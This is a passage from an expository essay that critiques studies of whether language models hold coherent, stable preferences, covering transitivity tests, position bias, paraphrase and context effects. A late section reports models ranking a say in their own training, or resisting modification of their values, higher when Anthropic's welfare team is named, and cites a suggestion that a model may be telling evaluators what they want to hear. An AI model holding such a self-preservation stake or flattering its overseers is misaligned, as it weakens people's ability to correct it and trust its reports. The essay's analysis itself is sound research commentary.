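*Strong stochastic transitivity* also requires x to beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, explains why a single scale leads to this condition. If choice probabilities depend only on how far apart two options lie on a line, and y lies between x and z, then x and z are at least as far apart as either neighbouring pair. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition. A Thurstonian model can violate it when some outcomes are noisier than others.

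Both conditions assume one underlying ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example of a chooser who has several. A student regularly offers his adviser two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and she picks the one closer to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in three rooms equally often. The places, from nearest to farthest, are A, B, C from the first room; B, C, A from the second; and C, A, B from the third. She therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although she follows a transitive ranking every day.

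A chooser like this one is a *mixture of orderings*. On each occasion the chooser draws one ranking at random from some collection and follows it. Another name for this is the general random utility model, since any draw of utilities without ties puts the options in some order. Mixtures have to satisfy the *triangle inequality*,

P(x beats y) + P(y beats z) − P(x beats z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time. Then y ranks above x in at most 10% of the draws, and z above y in at most 10%. So in at least 80% of the draws, x is above y and y is above z, which puts x above z. A mixture of orderings must therefore pick x over z at least 80% of the time. If the actual figure is 60%, the left side of the inequality is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, and no mixture can produce these choices.

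| x beats y | y beats z | x beats z | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The third row still gives the ranking x, y, z, because each option beats the next more than half the time. But it rules out a scale on which bigger gaps always produce more one-sided choices. The adviser in the last row shows that passing the mixture test doesn't guarantee a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found significant violations of the strong condition for every model and dataset it tested. It describes that condition as a property of all random utility models, but the adviser is a counterexample.

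### Lessons from experiments on people

The best-known evidence that people can be intransitive comes from Tversky (1969), *Intransitivity of Preferences*. His main experiment used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that a person may choose the larger prize. The odds of the first and last gambles differ noticeably, so the same person may choose the one more likely to win, making the preferences cyclic. Tversky showed each of the ten pairs 20 times, counted the majority choice as the preference, and reported consistent and predictable intransitivities.

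Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data, and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, using the triangle inequality instead of the weak condition. They found violations about as often as a test with a 5% error rate would produce by chance. Many of the choices that had looked intransitive were therefore compatible with people following a ranking each time, but not always the same one. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) describes human violations as rare and still debated.

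Regenwetter and colleagues also warn against measuring intransitivity by counting cycles. Suppose a chooser compares objects numbered 0 to 101 and always picks the larger number, with one exception. If the chooser picks 0 over 2, there is one cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If the chooser instead picks 0 over 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, changing one choice would restore a perfect ranking.

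### Cycle rates in language models

Mazeika and colleagues measured transitivity by sampling sets of three outcomes and estimating the probability that a model's preferences among them form a cycle. This probability fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, 25% of triads would be cycles, because the three choices can come out in eight equally likely ways and two of those are cycles. The measured rate is much lower, which rules out random choice. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triads, so even a 1% rate would mean roughly 207,000 cycles, and a ranking has none.

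The choice of outcomes also makes the test easier to pass. Nearly any chooser who understands the sentences will rank the asteroid impact last, well below a kayak, so no triad that contains the impact can form a cycle.

Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five levels of 100, from disasters to great benefits. It always picks the outcome from the higher level, but its choice between two outcomes in the same level is random the first time and stays the same after that. Only triads within a single level can form cycles. They make up 3.9% of all triads, and a quarter of them will be cycles, so the overall cycle rate is just under 1%. The best possible utilities for this model would also predict about 90% of held-out choices. With ten levels of 50, the cycle rate drops to 0.24% and the accuracy rises to 95%. A cycle rate below 1% is therefore good evidence that a model can tell disasters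 from benefits, but it doesn't show that the model ranks kayaks, horses and cloud storage accounts.

Noise also affects the cycle rate. Suppose a model chooses x over y, y over z, and x over z 60% of the time each. These choices satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity, yet single answers to the three questions will form a cycle 24% of the time. If the probabilities are instead 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99, the answers will form a cycle about 1% of the time. A model can therefore lower its cycle rate just by answering more consistently, and the larger models in the study were also more decisive.

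The study's adaptive procedure may have made the test harder because it asked mostly about pairs with similar utilities. Triads built from those pairs would contain more close calls than triads drawn from the whole list. The paper refers to an appendix for its method of sampling triads, but the appendix doesn't describe one.

### Gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used options that are much more alike. They tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half chat or instruct versions. The models chose between gambles from Tversky's set and two similar sets from a later experiment, with five gambles in each set. They presented every pair in both orders and in six formats, such as writing the chance of winning as "7/24" or "29.17%", and repeated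 each question with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in all.

They compared both the weak condition and the mixture of orderings with a statistical model that allowed any choice probabilities, for each language model, set and format. Of the 600 comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture and one against the weak condition. All 11 involved chat or instruct models, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format with percentages and a dollar sign.

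With five options, only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the weak condition, and only 5% satisfy the mixture. But a model with no preferences at all also passes both tests. If it always answers "Gamble 1", pooling the two orders gives a probability of one half for every pair, which satisfies both conditions. The mixture best described most of the data, including all of the base models' choices. This could mean that the models switch between rankings or that they hardly distinguish the gambles. The benchmark therefore found little evidence of intransitivity in these models, but it didn't show that they have a ranking.

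### Moral violations of similar severity

The most detailed test so far is *Do large language models rank moral values?*, whose authors include all three from the gamble study. It used seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each question gave one-sentence descriptions of two violations, such as a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon and a woman throwing her cat across a room, and asked which was morally worse.

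The researchers used human severity ratings to sort the descriptions into six blocks, each with one violation of each principle and 21 pairs. They asked about every pair in both orders and treated each order as a separate set of choices, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models, so the results contain no sampling noise. This ruled out Claude, which doesn't provide token probabilities, and meant running all five models with reasoning switched off.

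Each set of choices went through three tests. A set passes the weak test if there is a ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. The strict-certainty test raises the threshold to 90%. A set passes the mixture test if some combination of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven principles reproduces all 21 pairwise probabilities. The table's last column counts the triads that failed the weak test.

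| Model | Weak test | Strict-certainty test | Mixture test | Intransitive triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 420 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 4 of 420 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 9 of 420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 10 of 420 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 14 of 420 |
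| All five | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 39 of 2,100 (1.9%) |

A set of seven items is very unlikely to pass the weak test by luck. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose a winner in each of its 21 pairs, and only 0.24% of them form a ranking, so coin tosses would probably produce no rankings in 60 sets. The models produced 36. The other 24 sets had no ranking even though only 1.9% of the triads were intransitive, so a low rate of cycles doesn't guarantee a ranking, even of seven items. GPT-5.2 failed only in the second block, with the same three violations in both orders, and DeepSeek V3.2 also had those three violations.

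The low score on the mixture test matters less for whether a ranking exists, because a decisive model can easily fail the test while following a ranking. In one set, GPT-5.2 followed a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair and still failed. If x beats y and y beats z with probability 0.99 each, a mixture requires x to beat z with probability at least 0.98, so 0.95 fails even though the ranking is still clear.

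The order of presentation is a bigger problem. Swapping the two descriptions changed whether a set passed the weak test in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and block, and changed the ranking or the intransitive triads in 26.

The figure of 26 includes both small and very large changes. In 14 of the 30 cases, both orders gave a ranking, so the two rankings can be compared pair by pair. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, they disagreed on at most 3 of the 21 pairs. For the other three models, they disagreed on at least 17. In the fifth block, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the violations from worst to least bad as physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty. With the descriptions swapped, the order was loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care, which reverses every pair except emotional care and liberty.

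Choosing by position could explain such reversals. If the prompts list the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that always answers "1" will appear to rank them in that sequence, and swapping the descriptions will reverse the ranking. The model would pass all three tests both times without having any moral preference. Some of the 36 passes for Llama, Gemini and Grok may reflect the descriptions' positions in the prompt, whereas the rankings for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 depend mostly on what the descriptions say.

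### What averaging can hide

Studies of model values often average over many versions of a question before looking for a ranking. To test the effect of this, the researchers averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and repeated the tests. Four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed the mixture test on all 12 separate sets. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad. By contrast, Llama 4 Maverick's averages contained 11 intransitive triads out of 35, about as many as coin tosses would give.

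Averaging can turn a failure of the mixture test into a pass but never the reverse. If two sets of probabilities each come from a mixture of orderings, so does their average, because drawing from each mixture half the time gives another mixture of orderings. Averaging can change the result of the weak test in either direction. For example, one chooser may pick x over y, y over z and x over z with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives the ranking x, y, z. Another may have probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which gives y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which put x over y, y over z and z over x, forming a cycle.

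The paper concludes that averaging created a ranking that matched none of the separate sets. Its results support this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in both orders in the fourth block.

Whether averaging misleads also depends on the six blocks being averaged, which describe different acts. A model may reasonably find cruelty to a cat worse than cheating in one block and less bad in another. An average over blocks then describes typical examples of each principle, so it depends on which examples were used. People rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every block, which may be why physical care ranked first and loyalty last.

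Averaging over the two orders is better justified. If a habit of answering "1" adds the same amount to the log-odds of whichever option comes first, the average still favours the option the model prefers, though it can distort the gaps between options. The researchers tested single orders and averages of all 12 sets, but not averages of the two orders within a block. That test would most closely match the counterbalancing in most studies of model utilities, and they have published the data needed to run it.

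### Value ladders

Another approach is to change an outcome in a way that should make it better and check whether the model becomes more likely to choose it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did this in *Incoherent Values?* with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder. One ladder in their slides has "A human is happy for ten minutes" in the middle, a faint flicker of contentment at the bottom, and happiness more intense than any the person has felt before at the top.

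The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check the ladders and kept 100 of 146. They then tested ten models from 2024 to 2026, six of them with reasoning both on and off, which made 16 configurations. When they compared the steps of a ladder with one another, the models picked the better step 97.3% of the time on average. (They didn't run this part for the base version of GLM-4.5.)

They also compared all seven steps of each ladder with each of 30 fixed statements, such as one alligator being saved from death, asking each question ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the ladder option improves. Across models, an average of only 59.5% of the curves never fell, ranging from 10.1% for the GLM-4.5 base model to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

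Disagreement about the order of the steps can't explain all the failures. GPT-5.4 without reasoning put all the steps of 70 ladders in the expected order, in both presentation orders. Even if every curve from the other 30 ladders failed, nearly 29% of its curves would still have failed on ladders it ordered perfectly.

### Is a falling curve a cycle?

The slides describe a fall in the curve as a preference cycle, but there is a cycle only if the curve falls across the halfway line. If T3 and T4 are the third and fourth steps and X is the fixed statement, the claimed cycle is that the model prefers T4 to T3, T3 to X, and X to T4. If T3 beats X 90% of the time and T4 beats X 80% of the time, the curve falls but X still loses to both steps, so the ranking T4, T3, X agrees with all three majority choices.

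A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 violates strong stochastic transitivity, because T4 beats T3 and should beat X at least as often as T3 does. This is evidence against a utility scale with the same noise for every pair, which matters to anyone comparing gaps between utilities, but it is compatible with a ranking. The share of falling curves is therefore at best an upper limit on the share that contain this kind of cycle, and Ajayi and colleagues don't report how many of the falls crossed one half.

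Chance could also make a curve fall. The paper's example of a coherent curve has win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If these were a model's true probabilities and each step received 20 independent answers, the observed curve would rise or stay level throughout only about 40% of the time. A perfectly coherent model with these probabilities would therefore score below the 59.5% average.

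However, the answers in the experiment weren't independent. The researchers set the temperature to 0, where repeats add little, so most win rates would be close to 0, ½ or 1. Falls would then be fewer and more serious. If T3 beats X in both orders but T4 beats X in only one, the model prefers T3 to X but is indifferent between T4 and X. Since it also prefers T4 to T3, this violates even the weak condition. The paper describes most win rates as close to 0 or 1, so some of the falls are probably real contradictions. Its appendix defines several checks that would help separate these from noise, including a count of the falls that are too large to be chance, but the paper gives no results for them.

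Two other measures in the paper suggest that most curves go in the right direction. The first is a statistical test for an upward trend across the seven steps, which 77.2% of the curves passed on average. The second measures how closely the seven win rates fit a curve that only rises or only falls, and the average R² was 0.932, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, the trend test treats 20 near-identical answers as 20 separate pieces of evidence, and a steadily falling curve can score as well on R² as a rising one.

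These measures matter most for the GLM-4.5 base model. It had by far the lowest share of curves that never fell, but 87.4% of its curves had a significant upward trend. The researchers scored it from token probabilities, which rarely tie, so even a tiny dip between two steps counts as a failure. When a model answers with a letter instead, its curve can stay at 0 or 1 for several steps without such dips.

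A flat curve also passes the test. If a model prefers every version of ten minutes' happiness to saving the alligator, the curve stays at 1 throughout. Those choices are coherent, but they are easy for the same reason as comparing a kayak with an asteroid. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves without a fall and the lowest share with an upward trend, 58.0%. At least 22% of its curves must have passed without a detectable rise.

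### Reasoning and scale

The researchers ran six of the models with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Curves without a fall: off | On | Curves with an upward trend: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
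| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Reasoning increased the share of curves without a fall for every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. But reasoning also reduced the share of curves with an upward trend for all six models. It may have made some models more decisive about each fixed statement, which would flatten their curves and help them pass. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because reasoning also made the choices of all three GPT-5.4 models easier to predict from a ladder's steps, most of all for nano. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites further evidence from Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity, but fewer in models that used more reasoning tokens.

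The effect of model size is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, but in the ladder study GPT-5.4 mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had no fall in 60.0% of its curves, a slightly higher share than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Both findings could be right, because a larger model may separate disasters from benefits more reliably and still be inconsistent about finer differences. But three sizes of GPT-5.4 are too few to establish a trend, and the score used to compare them favors flat curves.

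The results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of the curves for ladders about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, so the models' choices are least coherent on subjects where people disagree most. This explanation is plausible, but the religion figure comes from one ladder and the personal freedom figure from three.

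## Does the ranking survive changes of wording, order and task?

When a researcher asks a model to choose between an asteroid impact and a kayak, the model sees only a sentence about each, so we observe a choice between sentences. To assign a utility to the outcome itself, we have to assume that an option keeps its place in the ranking when only its description changes. This assumption is called *description invariance*.

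Every scale, even an ordinal one, requires the ranking to survive changes of wording, order and task. Let x and x′ be two descriptions of the same outcome, and suppose a model picks x over y but y over x′. No single utility can represent that outcome, because it would have to be both above and below the utility of y. A test of transitivity won't detect the problem, since the ranking x, y, x′ can still be transitive. To detect it, we have to ask about the outcome under both descriptions.

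The ranking can also depend on which question is asked about the options. Two questions might each produce a perfectly consistent ranking of the same options, but in different orders. Each ranking would then have its own utility function, and there would be no basis for treating either as the model's own.

A model's ranking should stay the same when a question is translated, contains a typing error, or has its options relabelled or reordered, because these changes don't alter what the question means. A change in the ranking may be justified when the model is given a new task or audience, for example when the choice is placed inside a news article or the prompt says who is asking.

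### Surface checks on GPT-4o

Mazeika and colleagues tested how five kinds of change to the prompt affected their utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?", and renamed the options Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, or 1 and 2. They also placed the question after a long log from a software project. They fitted utilities separately for each variation and found high correlations throughout. The utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes hardly changed as the software log grew longer.

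For these two models, the broad order of outcomes doesn't depend on English or on the letters A and B. But the researchers used random utilities as their baseline, which is easy to beat on a list that runs from global devastation to $500,000.

Take the earlier example of a model that sorts 500 outcomes into five levels of 100, and suppose that every new wording reshuffles each level completely at random. The average rank correlation between two wordings is then

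1 − (100² − 1) / (500² − 1) = 0.96.

With ten levels of 50 outcomes each, the correlation is 0.99. A correlation this high can therefore occur even when outcomes of similar value have no stable order.

The software log is also a weaker test than it looks. The question that follows it is unrelated to software, so the test shows that the log doesn't distract the model, but not that the model would make the same choices as part of a task.

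None of the five checks reworded an outcome to emphasise a different side of it. For instance, none changed "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" to "Global poverty rates remain at 90% of their former level". This kind of rewording has a large effect on people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for responding to a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes, but was told that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that group, only 22% chose the first.

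Each participant in that experiment answered only one version, but the groups were similar, so the wording must have changed many people's choices. A language model whose choices changed in the same way would be no less coherent than people are, but we still couldn't assign a single utility to "200 of 600 people survive".

### When the answer is always "A"

Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results (counterbalancing) cancels out a tendency to choose the first option, but very different behaviours can produce the same 50% average.

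| Behaviour | x chosen when listed first | x chosen when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "B" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers x, with a strong habit of answering "A" | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% |

The last row shows a hypothetical model whose preference adds 1 to the log-odds of x and whose habit adds 6 to the log-odds of "A". With ten answers in each order, it would have about a 93% chance of producing exactly the same counts as a model that always answers "A".

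Mazeika and colleagues defend treating all of these cases as indifference. They argue that a model with no preference still has to answer, and that always giving the same letter is a strategy it has learned for doing so. As evidence, they report that when a pair has no clear favourite, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly tends to answer "B", each consistently across pairs. Across many models, utilities fitted to choices averaged over both orders also predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

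In one example, GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, and it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. It consistently picks the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. GPT-4o therefore responds to the options, and the researchers conclude that it is indifferent between $3,000 and the car.

All of this would also be true of a model that has both a preference and a habit, and follows whichever is stronger. The habit would push its choice the same way in every close pair. Averaging would cancel the habit and improve the predictions, even if the model were never indifferent. The habit would also decide the choice between $3,000 and the car if their values were close enough.

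A smaller change in the amount could separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should pick $3,100 over the car in both orders, assuming it prefers more money to less. If it has a habit of answering "A", it may still do so at $3,100. The researchers are unlikely to have happened on the one amount that exactly matches the car, so there is probably a range of amounts at which GPT-4o always answers "A". If $3,100 is in that range, counterbalancing would record GPT-4o as indifferent between the car and either amount, although it prefers $3,100 to $3,000. Indifference would then not be transitive, as with the listener who can't hear small differences in loudness.

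An average of 50% is therefore best read as a sign that the two outcomes were too close for the model's preference to overcome its habit of picking the same letter. This does little harm to the ranking of outcomes that are far apart, but it affects the close pairs that researchers need for measuring differences. Researchers who counterbalance already have the data to report the two orders separately, which would at least show whether the model was choosing at random or picking the same letter each time.

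Models' tendency to choose an option because of its position can be strong, and it varies with the subject. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first baby name 82% of the time, but the first number only 63%. If position either decides a pair completely or has no effect on it, 82% means that position decided 64% of the pairs. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no position bias with names, picking the first 51% of the time, but it favoured the second option with fictional cities, picking the first only 39% of the time. Researchers therefore can't simply subtract the bias measured on one list from the answers on another. Position can even determine a whole ranking, as the reversed moral rankings of three models suggest.

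### Fifty ways to ask for a preference

Blumer and colleagues studied choices that offer little reason to prefer one option over the other. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B on numbers below 1,000, common American first names and invented city names. For each subject, they made 200 pairs and asked about every pair in both orders with 50 paraphrases of one question, which gave 20,000 choices per model. They then tested whether any of 29 superficial features predicted the winner.

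In all five models, larger numbers won 70% to 79% of the time. Names more common among babies born in 2020 won 65% to 75% of the time. In four of the models, names that start with a vowel beat other names about three times out of four. The paper's title refers to an old finding that people match soft-sounding words like "bouba" to round shapes and sharp-sounding ones like "kiki" to spiky shapes. Names with more soft sounds won slightly more often.

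A preference for certain words violates description invariance when the words stand for something else, but not when they are the option itself, as with a preference for names that start with vowels. Many studies of model utilities describe outcomes with quantities, such as lives saved or dollars received. If a model favors large numbers in general, part of the utility of "1,000 lives" may come from the numeral rather than the lives. Comparing the model's choices when the same sum is written in dollars and in cents would be one way to test this.

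The choice among the 50 paraphrases also affected the results, accounting for between 1% and 20% of the variance in outcomes, depending on the model and subject. Sometimes the reason is obvious. When asked "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash chose in alphabetical order, and it chose in numerical order when the options were numbers. But "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" was sometimes an outlier too, and Blumer and colleagues found no clear explanation. Models tended to favour the first option more when the prompt was a command than when it was a question.

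Wording also affected how close the choices came to forming a ranking. In an earlier round of the experiment, the researchers estimated the smallest share of choices that any single ranking would have to contradict. For numbers, this share was 0.2% when they asked which number the model would put first, and a third when they asked which number it would "personally fancy". The first question produced almost perfectly transitive answers, but it was hardly about preference. A model can evidently pass a test of transitivity because the wording suggests an easy rule for sorting the options.

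Taking the majority answer across all 50 paraphrases produced fewer contradictions than a typical single wording: 17% for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names. But the result depends on which paraphrases the researcher included.

Changing the format of a survey question can also change a model's answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point answer scale. They listed the answers in ascending or descending order, and asked the model to reply with a number or with the words of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of human answers between countries.

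This may show less than it appears to, because a model that tends to answer "1" will seem to change its mind when "1" changes from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Averaging over both directions would remove much of this effect, as counterbalancing does for pairs. If a study used only one direction, an effect of the format could look like a national outlook.

### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

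In these experiments the model only had to answer questions. In practice, though, people usually give a model a task, and it expresses values while doing that task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare question with four deployment contexts: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, and a video blog script. The prompt named the context in a line before the options, and a line after them instructed the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The researchers found the same general patterns when they repeated the experiments with single-letter answers.

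The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected over 1.2 million choices in two experiments. The first experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were matters of fact (which country is more democratic, and which has the higher life expectancy). For each model and question, the researchers tested whether each pair of contexts led to different choices. The difference was significant in 37% of the 300 tests (40% for questions of taste and 31% for questions of fact), while chance alone would give about 5%.

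They ran the same test on Llama-3.3-70B after changing only the wording or the temperature.

| What changed | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The temperature result is what we would expect if temperature had no effect. The paraphrase result is also roughly what we would expect with no effect, since chance would produce three or more significant tests out of 30 about 19% of the time. Context clearly matters more than either. However, this comparison covers only country rankings on one model, and Blumer and colleagues' 50 paraphrases did change choices between names and numbers.

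Compared with their averages across the five contexts, all five models ranked countries of the Global North higher when they answered the bare question and countries of the Global South higher when they wrote for a vlog. An audit of these models that uses only the bare question will therefore overstate their average favouritism towards the North.

The second experiment followed the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes about human life, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, world events, and the fate of the model itself. In each context, each model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order. The researchers fitted a Thurstonian model for every context and compared the resulting rankings.

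The rank correlation between two contexts averaged 0.96, yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both can be true because a high correlation still allows many small changes in rank. If a model sorted 50 outcomes into five levels of ten and randomly reordered the outcomes within each level in every context, the average correlation would also be 0.96, and outcomes would move 3.3 places on average. In the experiment, they moved about 2.5 places.

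The figure of 60.8% overstates the instability. Five contexts form ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to change, and only 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant. Some changes are also side effects of others. If one outcome rises ten places, ten others each fall by one, even though their order relative to one another stays the same.

In Trhlik and colleagues' study, changes of context moved outcomes about as far in Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking as in Llama-3.1-8B's, by an average of 2.6 and 2.7 places. The changes were significant in 33% of comparisons for Claude and 12% for Llama-3.1-8B, probably because Claude's answers were less noisy, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. The paper describes Claude as the model most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B as the least, and suggests that sensitivity grows with capability. The share of significant changes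 supports this, but the average size of the changes doesn't. Outcomes moved least in the ranking of the larger Llama-3.3-70B, by an average of 1.5 places.

### Where the ranking moves

World events were the most stable domain, as expected for a list that includes nuclear war. Human life was much less stable. Its outcomes were one death averted, or one year of life added, in each of seven world regions. If a model always ranked averting a death above adding a year of life, but ordered the regions at random in every context, the rank correlation between contexts would still average 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B both averaged 0.80, so their order of regions may be barely stable. Mistral Small 4 averaged 0.95 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.98, which suggests that they kept nearly the same order whatever they were writing.

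This result shows that some models have a fairly stable order of regions and others may not, and that we can't tell which are which from an overall correlation of 0.96. That matters for claims that a model values lives in one country above lives in another. The result doesn't refute the claim about GPT-4o, which was not among the five models.

For both Llama models and Qwen, the outcomes about the model's own fate stayed in the same order among themselves in every context, but they moved up and down together relative to everything else, by about 2.5 places on average. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of its own values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing for a vlog, and in none in the other three contexts. Exchange rates also shifted.

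The Reddit context had the largest effect overall. Pairs of contexts that included it produced rank changes 39% larger than other pairs. It moved outcomes that involved owing money up Claude's ranking. The correlation between Claude's rankings of sums of money in different contexts fell as low as 0.60.

### Who is asking

Anthropic measures its models' preferences before release and reports them in a system card. According to the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic gave the model pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks and asked it to complete the one it preferred. The researchers repeated this with several other framings. In one, other AI agents would complete whatever the model left. In others, the model had to choose the more enjoyable or the more engaging task. The rankings correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89, which Anthropic calls relatively robust. This is lower than the 0.96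 for outcomes, perhaps because most of the tasks were everyday requests, with few extremes to keep the ranking stable.

The correlation fell to 0.48 when the question was which task was most helpful. This is a different question, so the lower correlation is not a failure of invariance. A person could also enjoy one job and think another more useful.

The same card describes an experiment that separates the effect of wording from the effect of audience more cleanly. The model had to choose between a change that would improve its own situation, such as having a say in its training, and a small success in helping a user. The researchers asked about each choice 30 times with different wordings and orders, and Claude Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. But when the prompt began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, the share of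 choices in favour of the model's own situation rose from 59% to 83%. (Another passage in the card gives 91% instead of 83%.) The share rose from 47% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 40% to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The wording of the prompt also affected Claude Opus 4.8's rankings. According to passages of its system card quoted in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the two changes the model ranked highest were a say in its training and a say in how its successors are deployed. They fell to ninth and twelfth place when the prompt didn't mention Anthropic.

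Anthropic's card explains this by citing the model's written reasoning, which treats these changes as speculative when nobody with the power to make them seems to be listening. In his commentary, Mowshowitz thinks the model may instead be telling the welfare team what it wants to hear. If Anthropic is right, the answers are consistent because the model is judging a different prospect in each case, whereas Mowshowitz's explanation implies that it is giving different answers about the same prospect.

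### When is it a different option?

Philosophers call this the problem of individuating options. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) discusses a man named Maurice, whose preferences form a cycle. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because refusing a mountain trip to stay home would be cowardly.

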